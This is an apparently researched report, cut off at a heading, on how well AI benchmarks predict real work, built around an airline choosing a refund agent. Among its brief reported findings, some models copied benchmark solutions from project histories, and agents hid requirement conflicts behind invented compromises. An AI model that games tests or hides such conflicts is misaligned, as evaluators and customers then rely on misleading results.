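*EvalSafetyGap* points out that a saturated benchmark still works as a coarse filter for buyers. If most current models score above 90% and one scores 60%, a buyer can probably drop that one, but has no good reason to prefer a model that scores 92% to one that scores 91%.

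A benchmark can also saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Without luck or memorised solutions, a model that solved every sound problem would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about three percentage points of improvement to measure.

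### Faulty answer keys

The public benchmark closest to the airline's refund agent is *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra. The agent being tested talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct state in the answer key. The benchmark includes 50 airline tasks, such as cancellations, changes and refunds.

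Nearly half of those tasks are faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Cuadron and colleagues with finding errors in 24 of the 50, and uses only the other 26 in its experiments. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate check that found faults in 25. The answer key contradicted the airline's policy in nine of these, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had a database or grading error. The two groups agreed on 20 faulty tasks and 21 sound ones but disagreed about the other nine, so even experts with the full records may not agree on which tasks are fair.

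*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, describes a faulty task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. The answer key lists $1,628 because it wrongly includes the flights the customer had just cancelled. The benchmark therefore counts the task as failed, even though the agent made the right changes and gave the right total.

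Kirgis and colleagues used pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at the same task, to measure how much the faults matter. Across 13 agents, the average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average agent therefore reliably passed the equivalent of about ten tasks, nearly all of them sound.

But Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that almost every agent failed and checked whether those failures were deserved. This method can't find tasks that agents passed undeservedly, so 40.0% may be too high.

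Software benchmarks have similar problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. A review by AI agents under human supervision classed 200 (27%) as broken, and a review by software engineers classed 249 (34%) as broken. Even on the lower count, nearly eight points of the best score, 80.3%, must have come from tasks classed as broken. Some of those passes may be deserved, because one of the faults is a test too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and a complete fix would pass it too. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about another audit of the whole set, reports a lower share, with 15–24% of tasks unsolvable as written.

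OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI now recommends neither SWE-Bench Pro nor SWE-bench Verified, and has asked others to build a new benchmark. OpenAI is an interested party, since Anthropic's models held the top score on SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. But OpenAI published its examples in detail, and SWE-bench Verified was its own product.

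### Tuning to a leaderboard

Once a score affects sales, developers will work on whatever raises it. This can distort the result even if they don't train on the answers. As Bean and colleagues point out, people keep the methods that happen to do well on a popular benchmark, so over time the methods fit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had seen public benchmarks lose their value in this way.

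It is hard to measure how much of a score comes from tuning, because companies rarely disclose what they optimise for. Kirgis and colleagues give some indication by citing an analysis in which improving the scaffold raised the performance of leading models on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. A leaderboard entry may therefore reflect weeks of work on a scaffold that the airline will not use.

Developers also choose which tasks to run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Developers usually leave tasks out because those tasks don't run reliably on their computers, but the omissions can still change a ranking. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks would score only 71.6% on the full set if it failed the remaining 23.

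### Passing the test without doing the job

Automatic scoring usually relies on a proxy, something easy to check that normally goes along with doing the job. In τ-bench the proxy is mostly the state of the database. If a passenger asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing has the same effect. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, no matter how many repeated attempts must succeed. That is well above the 20.8% that real agents averaged on pass^5, which requires success on all five attempts, because an agent that tries to help can make mistakes.

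The problem persists in τ²-bench, the newer version. *Veritas* (November 2026) identifies 24 airline tasks on which the automatic check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. Refusing properly is a large part of a refund agent's job, so the airline's own test has to check that the agent looked up the ticket and explained the decision.

Two agents with the same score can also differ in ways that cost money. In 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a model grader to count how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that chose between them on pass^5 alone would have missed this difference, though both models are old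 and 13 tasks is a small sample.

Software benchmarks use automatic tests as a proxy for whether the people who maintain a project would accept a change. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the two. METR had four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's 12 projects review 296 changes written by AI and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them which were which.

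The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from reviewers, and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. On average, the adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

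METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review, and that better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, but newer models still seem to have some trouble meeting the maintainers' standard. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks in a benchmark by the company Cognition that uses this standard. Those tasks are hard by design, so the figure isn't comparable with METR's.

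### The case for public scores

Public scores are free for the airline, and the tests behind them get outside scrutiny that private tests rarely get. Two outside groups were able to find the faulty airline tasks because Sierra had published them with the answers. A supplier's private test may contain just as many errors.

Public scores also seem to reflect something general about a model. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the 96 model configurations on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study as of 6 July 2026. Four of the 12 imitate paid work or the use of tools, including two from the τ-bench family. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average on those 11 accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a more detailed summary of its strengths raised this to 81%. A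 buyer who knows a model's average therefore already knows most of what they would learn from its score on another public benchmark.

Much of this agreement arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests will rank a model from 2024 below one from 2026. In Zhu's data, release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variance. The agreement is probably weaker among the models the airline is choosing between, which are all on sale in the same month. The hidden benchmarks were themselves public benchmarks from the same leaderboard, and Zhu had no workplace results to compare them with.

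Other comparisons give mixed results, which depend largely on how similar the two tests are:

- *GreekMMLU* (2026) compares the public and private halves of an exam-style test in Greek. Models' scores on the two halves have correlations above 0.98, so keeping questions private makes little difference to a ranking when the questions are otherwise alike.
- *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of office-assistant tasks, ranks models much as two hard exam-style benchmarks do, with correlations above 0.9. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, is lower, at 0.74. These figures cover 24 or 31 models.
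- *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares benchmark scores with human preferences for models that answer in Basque. Basque benchmarks agree well with the human ranking, with a correlation above 0.80. Spanish benchmarks, on average, show no correlation with it.

The hardest test of the defence is *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by Gevers and Daelemans (2026), a different paper from the audit of the same name. They gave 23 open-weight models four well-known tests of common sense, repaired versions of the same tests, and eight tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They then checked whether the common-sense scores helped predict performance on the eight tasks beyond what model size and general test scores already predicted. The scores clearly helped with two tasks, which involved false beliefs and physically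 plausible stories. They helped less, or less consistently, with four others, and hardly at all with sarcasm and one other social task.

The repaired tests predicted no better than the originals, so removing bad questions doesn't necessarily make a test more useful to a buyer. But some of the eight tasks had only a few dozen items, and all eight were academic tests too.

Evidence from actual work is scarcer. METR's maintainers are one example. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites another, a study in which scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with clinical performance. (Benchmarks built from professional tasks come closer to work than exams do, though they are still benchmarks.)

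All this supports using public scores to make a shortlist. The airline can drop models that lag far behind on several benchmarks, giving most weight to tests that involve customers, tools and written policies. It can treat small differences as ties until someone has shown that they are larger than chance would produce. The airline will be choosing among the best five models, and a correlation of 0.9 across 30 models of very different strength is compatible with almost any order among those five.

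### Is the gap predictable?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the gap between benchmark performance and reliability in production is "structurally predictable". They start with a simple formula for a model's score, s:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, for instance from contamination, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. B is highest when many questions are about as difficult as the best models can manage, and contamination lowers B. As models improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them, so B falls and the noise grows. If the noise is typically two points when B is 1, it is four points when B is 0.5. New hard questions would restore B, but only a few experts can write them, and they charge high fees.

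This is a reasonable account of why benchmarks become less useful over time, but it doesn't establish that models will do worse in production than their scores suggest. Noise can push a score up as easily as down, so a consistent gap must come from ξ, and Esposito and Zhang assume a bias there without deriving its size. They also assume that real business tasks resemble the hard questions more than the easy ones. That may be true of legal advice, but most refund requests are probably routine, and a benchmark of routine requests could be saturated and still represent the work well.

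Esposito and Zhang's data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI, and cover more than 1,000 people. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people who did the hardest quarter of tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter. This is evidence that expert judgement is scarce, but Esposito and Zhang didn't measure any system's performance in production. They list as an open question how much of the reported progress on benchmarks is genuine.

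The measured cases support a weaker version of the claim. Before deployment, a careful buyer can identify many of the reasons a score might mislead, and sometimes the direction of the error. Leaked answers and weak checks make scores too high, while wrong answer keys usually make them too low. τ-bench's airline tasks have both kinds of fault, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. Nobody has yet shown that they can predict the size of the error.

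The airline could try this on a small scale. Before running any of its own refund cases, it could use the public scores of five shortlisted models to write down a prediction of how they will rank on those cases and how large the gaps between them will be. It could then run the cases and compare the results with its predictions.

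## What do tests drawn from real professional work show?

In tests drawn from real professional work, the best AI agents get most of the details of a job right but complete far fewer whole jobs to the required standard. Results vary a lot with the field of work, the software around the model and the strictness of the marking. Most of these tests are still benchmarks, but they are closer than exams to what an organisation would test for itself.

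### How they differ from exams

An exam-style benchmark consists of complete questions with short answers that a program can check. AlphaEval, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues published with their survey of AI companies, has different kinds of tasks. In one, the agent receives 24 CVs for an internship at a start-up accelerator, some as PDFs and some as images, and has to pick exactly six people. One requirement is clear, which is at least one earlier internship of more than three months. Another is a passion for new technology, and the agent has to decide what counts as evidence of that. The answer key is the list of people the accelerator chose to interview.

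A task that closely resembles professional work comes from an actual job, has messy inputs and incomplete instructions, and is judged by a standard set by people who do the work. Few tests have all these features. For example, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals mark the results, but its prompts included all the necessary background.

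### AlphaEval's scores

AlphaEval has 94 tasks from seven companies. Lu and colleagues ran them on 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products (the scaffolds). Scores run from 0 to 100, often with credit for partly correct work. The overall score is the average of the scores in six fields, so the 11 tasks in human resources count as much as the 23 in procurement.

| Field | Example of a task | Tasks | Main way of marking | Average score | Best score |
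|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | Report on which well-funded AI agent start-ups survived | 11 | Model grader | 62.0 | 76.36 |
| Procurement and operations | Choose the cheapest suitable parts from a list of 2,000 | 23 | Program checks the constraints | 61.7 | 88.09 |
| Software engineering | Build a poetry app from a 200-line specification | 11 | Automatic tests of the app | 56.3 | 70.95 |
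| Finance and investment | Write a market report from a start-up's business plan | 22 | Model grader | 55.8 | 70.35 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | Calculate the dates of visits in a clinical trial | 16 | Model grader and numerical checks | 38.6 | 50.06 |
| Human resources | Choose six of 24 applicants | 11 | Comparison with real interview decisions | 30.0 | 38.91 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in every field, in one product or another. Its overall score was highest in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 64.41, compared with 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2's scores varied more, from 39.47 in Claude Code to 54.91 in GitHub Copilot.

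The figures from Lu and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal, though it made little difference for some models. This is weaker than their conclusion that the choice of scaffold matters as much as the choice of model. Inside Claude Code, the six models' scores span 25 points, more than the gap between products for any single model. Three of the other models ran in two products each, and their scores differed by about one point.

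The differences in scores between fields are hard to interpret because each field is marked differently. If the accelerator interviewed six of the 24 applicants, an agent picking six at random would score 25 on average, so the human resources average of 30.0 would be barely better than guessing. But hiring decisions are partly arbitrary, and a second recruiter with the same CVs might choose a different six. In procurement, the core tasks are pass or fail because a plan that breaks one constraint is useless to the buyer.

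Claude Opus 4.6 was also the model grader, and it may have favoured its own work. That can't fully explain its lead, because it also did best in procurement, where a program checks the work.

Lu and colleagues also convert the scores into money. They estimate that the 94 tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours and cost $154,000 to $231,000, and that the best combination delivered $110,000 to $165,000 of that value. They multiply each field's score by its labour cost, which assumes that a report with a score of 60 is worth 60% of a good one, but it is probably worth less if the client has to redo it.

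AlphaEval dates from April 2026, and its scores are out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since. The kinds of mistakes it found may persist in those models.

### Six ways of failing

Lu and colleagues read through failed runs and describe six types of failure:

- Cascading errors: an agent that gets the first day of a clinical trial wrong calculates the wrong date for every later visit.
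- Poor subjective judgement: agents could extract qualifications from a CV but struggled to infer softer qualities. They scored two to three times as high on tasks with measurable criteria as on tasks that needed an overall judgement.
- Failed research: Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures from an old funding round of Harvey, a legal AI company, as if they described the latest one. No model reported the distressed sale of another start-up, Robin AI, because ordinary searches mostly return success stories.
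- Contradictions between sections: a report put the size of a market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later.
- Misread constraints: agents met the stated goal but broke an unstated rule. When the requirements conflicted and no solution existed, most responses presented an invented compromise instead of pointing out the conflict.
- Wrong format: the analysis was reasonable, but the next step in the client's process couldn't use the file.

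Lu and colleagues describe all six as invisible to programming benchmarks, which seems too strong for some of them. An early mistake can spread through a program too, and automatic tests often reject output in the wrong format. Misread constraints are probably the greatest danger for the airline. If two fare rules give different answers for the same ticket, the agent should hand the case to staff. If it invents a compromise instead, it will pay out the wrong amount and give a plausible explanation.

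### Finding out what the customer wants

Some professional work involves finding out what needs to be done. Companies that sell AI employ forward-deployed engineers to work with a customer's staff, find out what they need and build it. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over this role. The researchers, who work at Oracle, recreated one real project in which a human engineer spent four months building a system for a team in a large enterprise. The system turns plain-language questions into SQL, the language for querying databases.

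In the discovery phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer. It was given 17 requirements from the real project and six matters the real customer had never decided. It opened with a vague request, such as one for "something accurate and responsive", and answered the agent's questions. The agent then submitted a list of requirements. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs at each of three levels of vagueness.

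Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of the withheld requirements, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 81.1%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 78.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 75.2%. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, recovered 49.4%. Asking too few questions was part of the problem, since the models that recovered less than 50% asked for clarification fewer than four times on average. The final list also omitted 21.2% of the facts that the customer had disclosed to the agents.

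A more detailed opening request didn't reliably help. Fourteen of the requirements were missing from every opening. Claude models recovered 53.6% of these after the most detailed opening and 71.4% after the vaguest, perhaps because a detailed request makes it seem that little is left to ask. These figures are approximate, because a model grader judged which requirements were recovered, and human auditors agreed with only 70.6% of its decisions. The difference between the two Opus models is far too small to be meaningful.

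In the delivery phase, agents received the requirements and trained a small model to do the job. The customer had three acceptance criteria:

1. At least 60% of the model's queries return the right result on Spider, a public benchmark of database questions.
2. At most ten of 100 real questions from the customer lead to a query that the database can't compile, meaning that it can't run the query at all.
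3. For 90% of the customer's questions, the model produces a query in under 15 seconds on ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that usually run AI.

Four models each did this twice, once with a plan they fixed in advance and once with a plan they could change as they worked. Two of the eight runs (25%) met all three criteria: GPT-5.6 Sol with a fixed plan and GPT-6.1 Sol with a changeable one. The human engineer's system also met them, and its accuracy on Spider (79.9%) was higher than that of either run (76.1% and 71.6%, respectively).

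Six of the eight runs met the criterion on the public benchmark, but three of those six failed on the customer's own questions. Grok 4.7 scored within half a point of the best agent on Spider but produced 13 queries that wouldn't compile. This is a small but direct example of a good benchmark score not leading to good performance in use. The real gap may be larger, because the second criterion only requires a query to compile, and a query that compiles can still answer the wrong question.

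The 25% figure is rough. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times in each of two arrangements, only one of the six runs met every criterion. In another comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly failed on speed in one scaffold and passed in another.

Unstated meaning causes trouble in much smaller requests too. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave agents 150 customer support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. This test is one of the closest to the airline's situation. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks. In one, the agent had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". A customer had written that her son used her card without permission, that she only noticed when the package arrived, and that she needed her money back. GPT-5 read the message but didn't list it as a return, although the customer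 clearly had the goods. In another, a customer explained which name her account should be under, and GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2, the best model in that test, failed about 40% of the tasks. Newer models would presumably do better. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies data and simulated workplaces for training agents, so the company benefits from evidence that agents need more training.

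### Passing the checks but failing the job

ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal operations, built EnterpriseOps-Gym to test agents in that kind of software. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes an independent run of the benchmark's 1,117 tasks. In one task, which is to prepare for an audit, the agent has to create a folder with four documents, share it with two auditors until 28 February, mark two technical incidents as resolved but not closed, and delete an old report. Five automatic checks then examine the final state of the databases, and the agent has to pass all five.

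In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the ranking. It passed 79% of the individual checks but only 51% of the tasks. Tasks in human resources and IT support, which involve many rules, were the hardest, with success rates of 26% and 28%, compared with 58% for email tasks. In early December Claude Fable 5 was still first on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, at 51.1%, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.4%. Artificial Analysis had by then tested newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The remaining tasks may be hard, but some may also be faulty, as many of τ-bench's airline tasks were, and leaderboard scores don't show which.

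The audit task also has gaps in its marking. Its five checks cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access. As Artificial Analysis describes them, they don't cover whether the old report is gone or what the documents contain, so an agent could pass with four blank files.

The difference between checks and whole tasks is even larger in law. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, supplied 120 private tasks for Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. In a public example of the format, the agent reads a company's contracts before a takeover and reports on the clauses that a change of owner would trigger. Three model graders check each document against a list of criteria. A task counts as passed only if the document meets every criterion and has no material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance.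 These were some of the results in early December 2026:

| System | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Most of the gap between criteria met and tasks passed is due to arithmetic. If a task had, say, 27 independent criteria and an agent had a 94.4% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all of them would be 0.944^27, or about 21%. Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the four but still passed few tasks, because its documents contained many more false statements than those from OpenAI's systems.

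Which figure a buyer should use depends on whether someone checks the work before it takes effect. A lawyer who reads every draft can add a missing clause, so a system that meets 94% of the criteria may save hours. The airline's agent pays refunds that nobody else checks, and paying the right amount to the wrong card is a failure, so the stricter figure is a better measure for that kind of work.

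### Comparisons with human experts

GDPval compares models with people directly. Patwardhan and colleagues, at OpenAI, recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a model's work against a human's without being told which was which. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the first seven models, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results, the best model reached roughly 74%.

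The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so some of these verdicts depended on taste. They could also sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

These results don't mean that models can do 74% of the work in these occupations, because GDPval excludes work that needs private company software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. Epoch AI describes GDPval's tasks as "well-specified", and the models did worse in a separate experiment when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the background from the prompts.

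Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs current models on GDPval tasks and compares them with each other, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26. On the standard Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 comparisons in 100, so the three are effectively tied. Because the ratings are relative, a buyer can't use them to tell whether any of the models is good enough.

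Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* is a harder test of office work, with 91 tasks in four simulated projects that each last several weeks. The agent has to find requirements hidden among thousands of files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796.

OpenAI's systems hold eight of the top 15 places in the legal test and none of the top 15 in either test of office work. They may be better suited to legal work, but the tests are also marked differently. The legal test gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, and OpenAI's systems produce very few. The office tests rely largely on which of two documents the grader prefers, and AA-Briefcase counts presentation separately. A buyer therefore needs to consider what a test rewards as well as the field it covers.

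### Work that the tests leave out

Most agent benchmarks cover a narrow part of the economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched a large sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics (mainly programming), a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Lu and colleagues cite this mismatch as part of the case for AlphaEval.

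Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and check. They found a similar pattern in skills. Benchmarks mainly test finding information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people, which is a large part of handling an angry passenger.

But employment is an imperfect measure because, as Wang and colleagues accept, an agent that can program may be useful in many other fields. They also used GPT-5 to match tasks to occupations, though it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 examples. The study dates from March 2026, before Artificial Analysis started its legal test.

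A more generous count gives similar results. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to 24 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities and none to the other 17, which are physical or managerial. Some of the covered activities also have little relevant testing. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21 benchmarks, but they include several versions of the exam-style MMLU and a test of machine translation. A hospital would learn very little from those tests about how a system treats its patients.

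### Would the results hold at another firm?

These tests include few cases for any one kind of work. AlphaEval has 11 tasks in human resources, the legal test has five for each of its 24 practice areas, and the study of forward-deployed engineers recreates a single project. An airline that wanted evidence about refunds would find only a few relevant tasks in any of them.

Testers who want results for every new model tend to use model graders, mainly because grading by experts takes so long. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That could come to nearly 2,000 hours per model, or about a year of full-time work, though experts could save time by ranking several documents together. Model graders are cheaper but introduce errors of their own. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with experts 66% of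 the time, and they don't consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

Many of the organisations behind these tests have something to sell. Harvey, ServiceNow and Surge AI work in the markets their tests cover, and some of AlphaEval's researchers work at MiraclePlus, a start-up accelerator. A company can shape a test without altering any score, by choosing tasks that resemble its own customers' work or that current models do badly. These commercial interests don't make the results wrong, though, and OpenAI's first GDPval results ranked a competitor's model first.

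Results may also not carry over between firms in the same field. AlphaEval covers six fields with only seven companies, so it can hardly measure how much firms within a field differ. Its shortlisting task tests whether an agent's choices match the preferences of one accelerator, and another employer might have interviewed different people. Standards also change over time. Several of AlphaEval's partners raised theirs during the project as the agents improved.

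The failures are probably more useful to the airline than the scores. A score from a computer retailer depends on that retailer's products, policies and tools. But passengers will also ask for their money back without using the word "refund", and the airline can check whether its own agent understands them.

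## How does an organisation build a test of its own?

To build its own test, an organisation has to decide what the result is for, collect cases that resemble the work, settle the right answer to each one and set a pass mark. It then has to try the test out and correct it. Settling the answers tends to be the hardest part, because people who know a job well rarely write down everything they know. Two published procedures, from AlphaEval and a US standards agency, are useful guides, but the airline still has to choose its own refund cases and decide how many mistakes it can tolerate.

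### AlphaEval's four stages

Lu and colleagues say any organisation can use the method behind AlphaEval. In the first stage, partner engagement, they looked for companies that had real tasks with substantial end products, relied on AI agents to earn money, and had experts who would help design the marking. An airline testing its own agent doesn't need to find a partner, but it needs to free up refunds staff who know the rules.

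The second stage, requirement elicitation, took about a month per company, with at least one meeting a week. The companies demonstrated their work from start to finish, and it was often much more complicated than they had first described. One company that handles clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers found that the job took four steps of reasoning, including extracting the rules that determine when a form is due. The researchers and each company then agreed on which part of the job to test, and experts supplied or checked the answers, drawing on real business decisions where they could.

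In the third stage, task formalisation, the company turns each task into a standard package. It contains the request, left as vague as it was in real life, settings such as a time limit, the input files, and a marking script, sometimes with a reference answer. Every AlphaEval task uses at least two types of check, and the average is 2.8. The script combines them into a score:

s = Σ wₖeₖ

Here eₖ is the result of check k, and wₖ is the weight that experts give it. A weighted sum is reasonable for a market report, but it would be dangerous for refunds. Suppose the airline gives a weight of 0.5 to the amount, 0.3 to the card and 0.2 to the explanation. An agent that sends the right amount to a stranger's card, with a clear explanation, scores 0.7. The airline needs a rule that a payment to the wrong card fails the whole case.

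In the last stage, iterative validation, the researchers ran leading agents on the tasks, reviewed the results with the company and corrected the marking, usually in three or four rounds.

Lu and colleagues warn that a task loses much of its difficulty if its writers remove all the ambiguity. Ambiguity can also make a task unfair, as ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer did in some of τ-bench's airline tasks. A passenger's message can be as vague as real ones, provided that the experts agree on what the agent should do about it.

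### NIST's draft framework

On 7 August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a draft of a more general procedure. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is intended to help organisations develop assessments suited to their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), the term has a stricter meaning in AI research, where researchers in this tradition borrow from formal software verification and try to guarantee a minimum or average level of performance. This requires a deep understanding of how a system works, which is often missing for general-purpose models. NIST has the more modest aim of providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while limiting harm.

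The procedure has four stages, which Marks (2026) lists in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The organisation states its objectives ("articulate and organize"), works out what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and interprets the results for whoever makes the decision ("synthesize and interrogate").

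The finished assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. For the airline, an Event could be a session in which employees pose as angry passengers, and a Tool could be the program that compares each payment with the fare rules. Both would produce data on a Block such as payment accuracy, which is one part of handling refunds well. The draft also includes an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on running one.

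NIST leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* takes the same approach in a related project, on the grounds that AI and the methods for testing it are changing too quickly for detailed prescriptions. (NIST has a separate draft for the narrower job of running automated benchmarks on language models, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.)

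The comment period closed on 6 October 2026. In early December, NIST's list of AI news included no revised or final version. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the list also omitted the August draft. NIST asked commenters for input on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so even these basic definitions may change.

The two procedures are useful for different parts of the work. AlphaEval's is much more specific about turning a loosely described job into a case that a computer can run and mark. Researchers have used it with seven companies, but they did much of the work themselves, so it isn't clear how well a company would manage alone. It ends with a score, and none of its four stages covers setting a pass mark. NIST's procedure begins with the organisation's objectives and ends with interpreting the results, so it is a better guide to what the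 airline has to do before and after writing its cases.

### The decision and the unacceptable outcomes

The airline might ask whether the refund agent may pay refunds of up to $500 without staff approval, on tickets bought through the airline's website, from 1 March. That is specific enough to test, whereas asking whether the agent is "good" is too vague. The test then excludes tickets bought from travel agencies, and if a larger refund is due, the agent should pass the request to staff.

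The airline then lists the outcomes it can't accept, preferably before anyone has seen how the agent behaves. The refunds, fraud and customer complaints teams will probably produce different lists, so all of them are worth asking. The combined list might include sending money to a card that wasn't used for the booking, refunding the same ticket twice, and disclosing someone else's travel plans. It should also include refusing to pay money that the airline legally owes, which the fraud team may not think of.

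Past incidents are another source. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, collects NIST's advice on measuring risk, which includes testing a system under conditions similar to known incidents, and stress-testing it in likely scenarios, such as heavy load, with help from experts in the field. For an airline, the obvious scenario is a storm that cancels 300 flights in a day. Thousands of passengers write at once, and the records still list some flights as "delayed" when passengers already know the flights won't leave.

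### Choosing 200 cases

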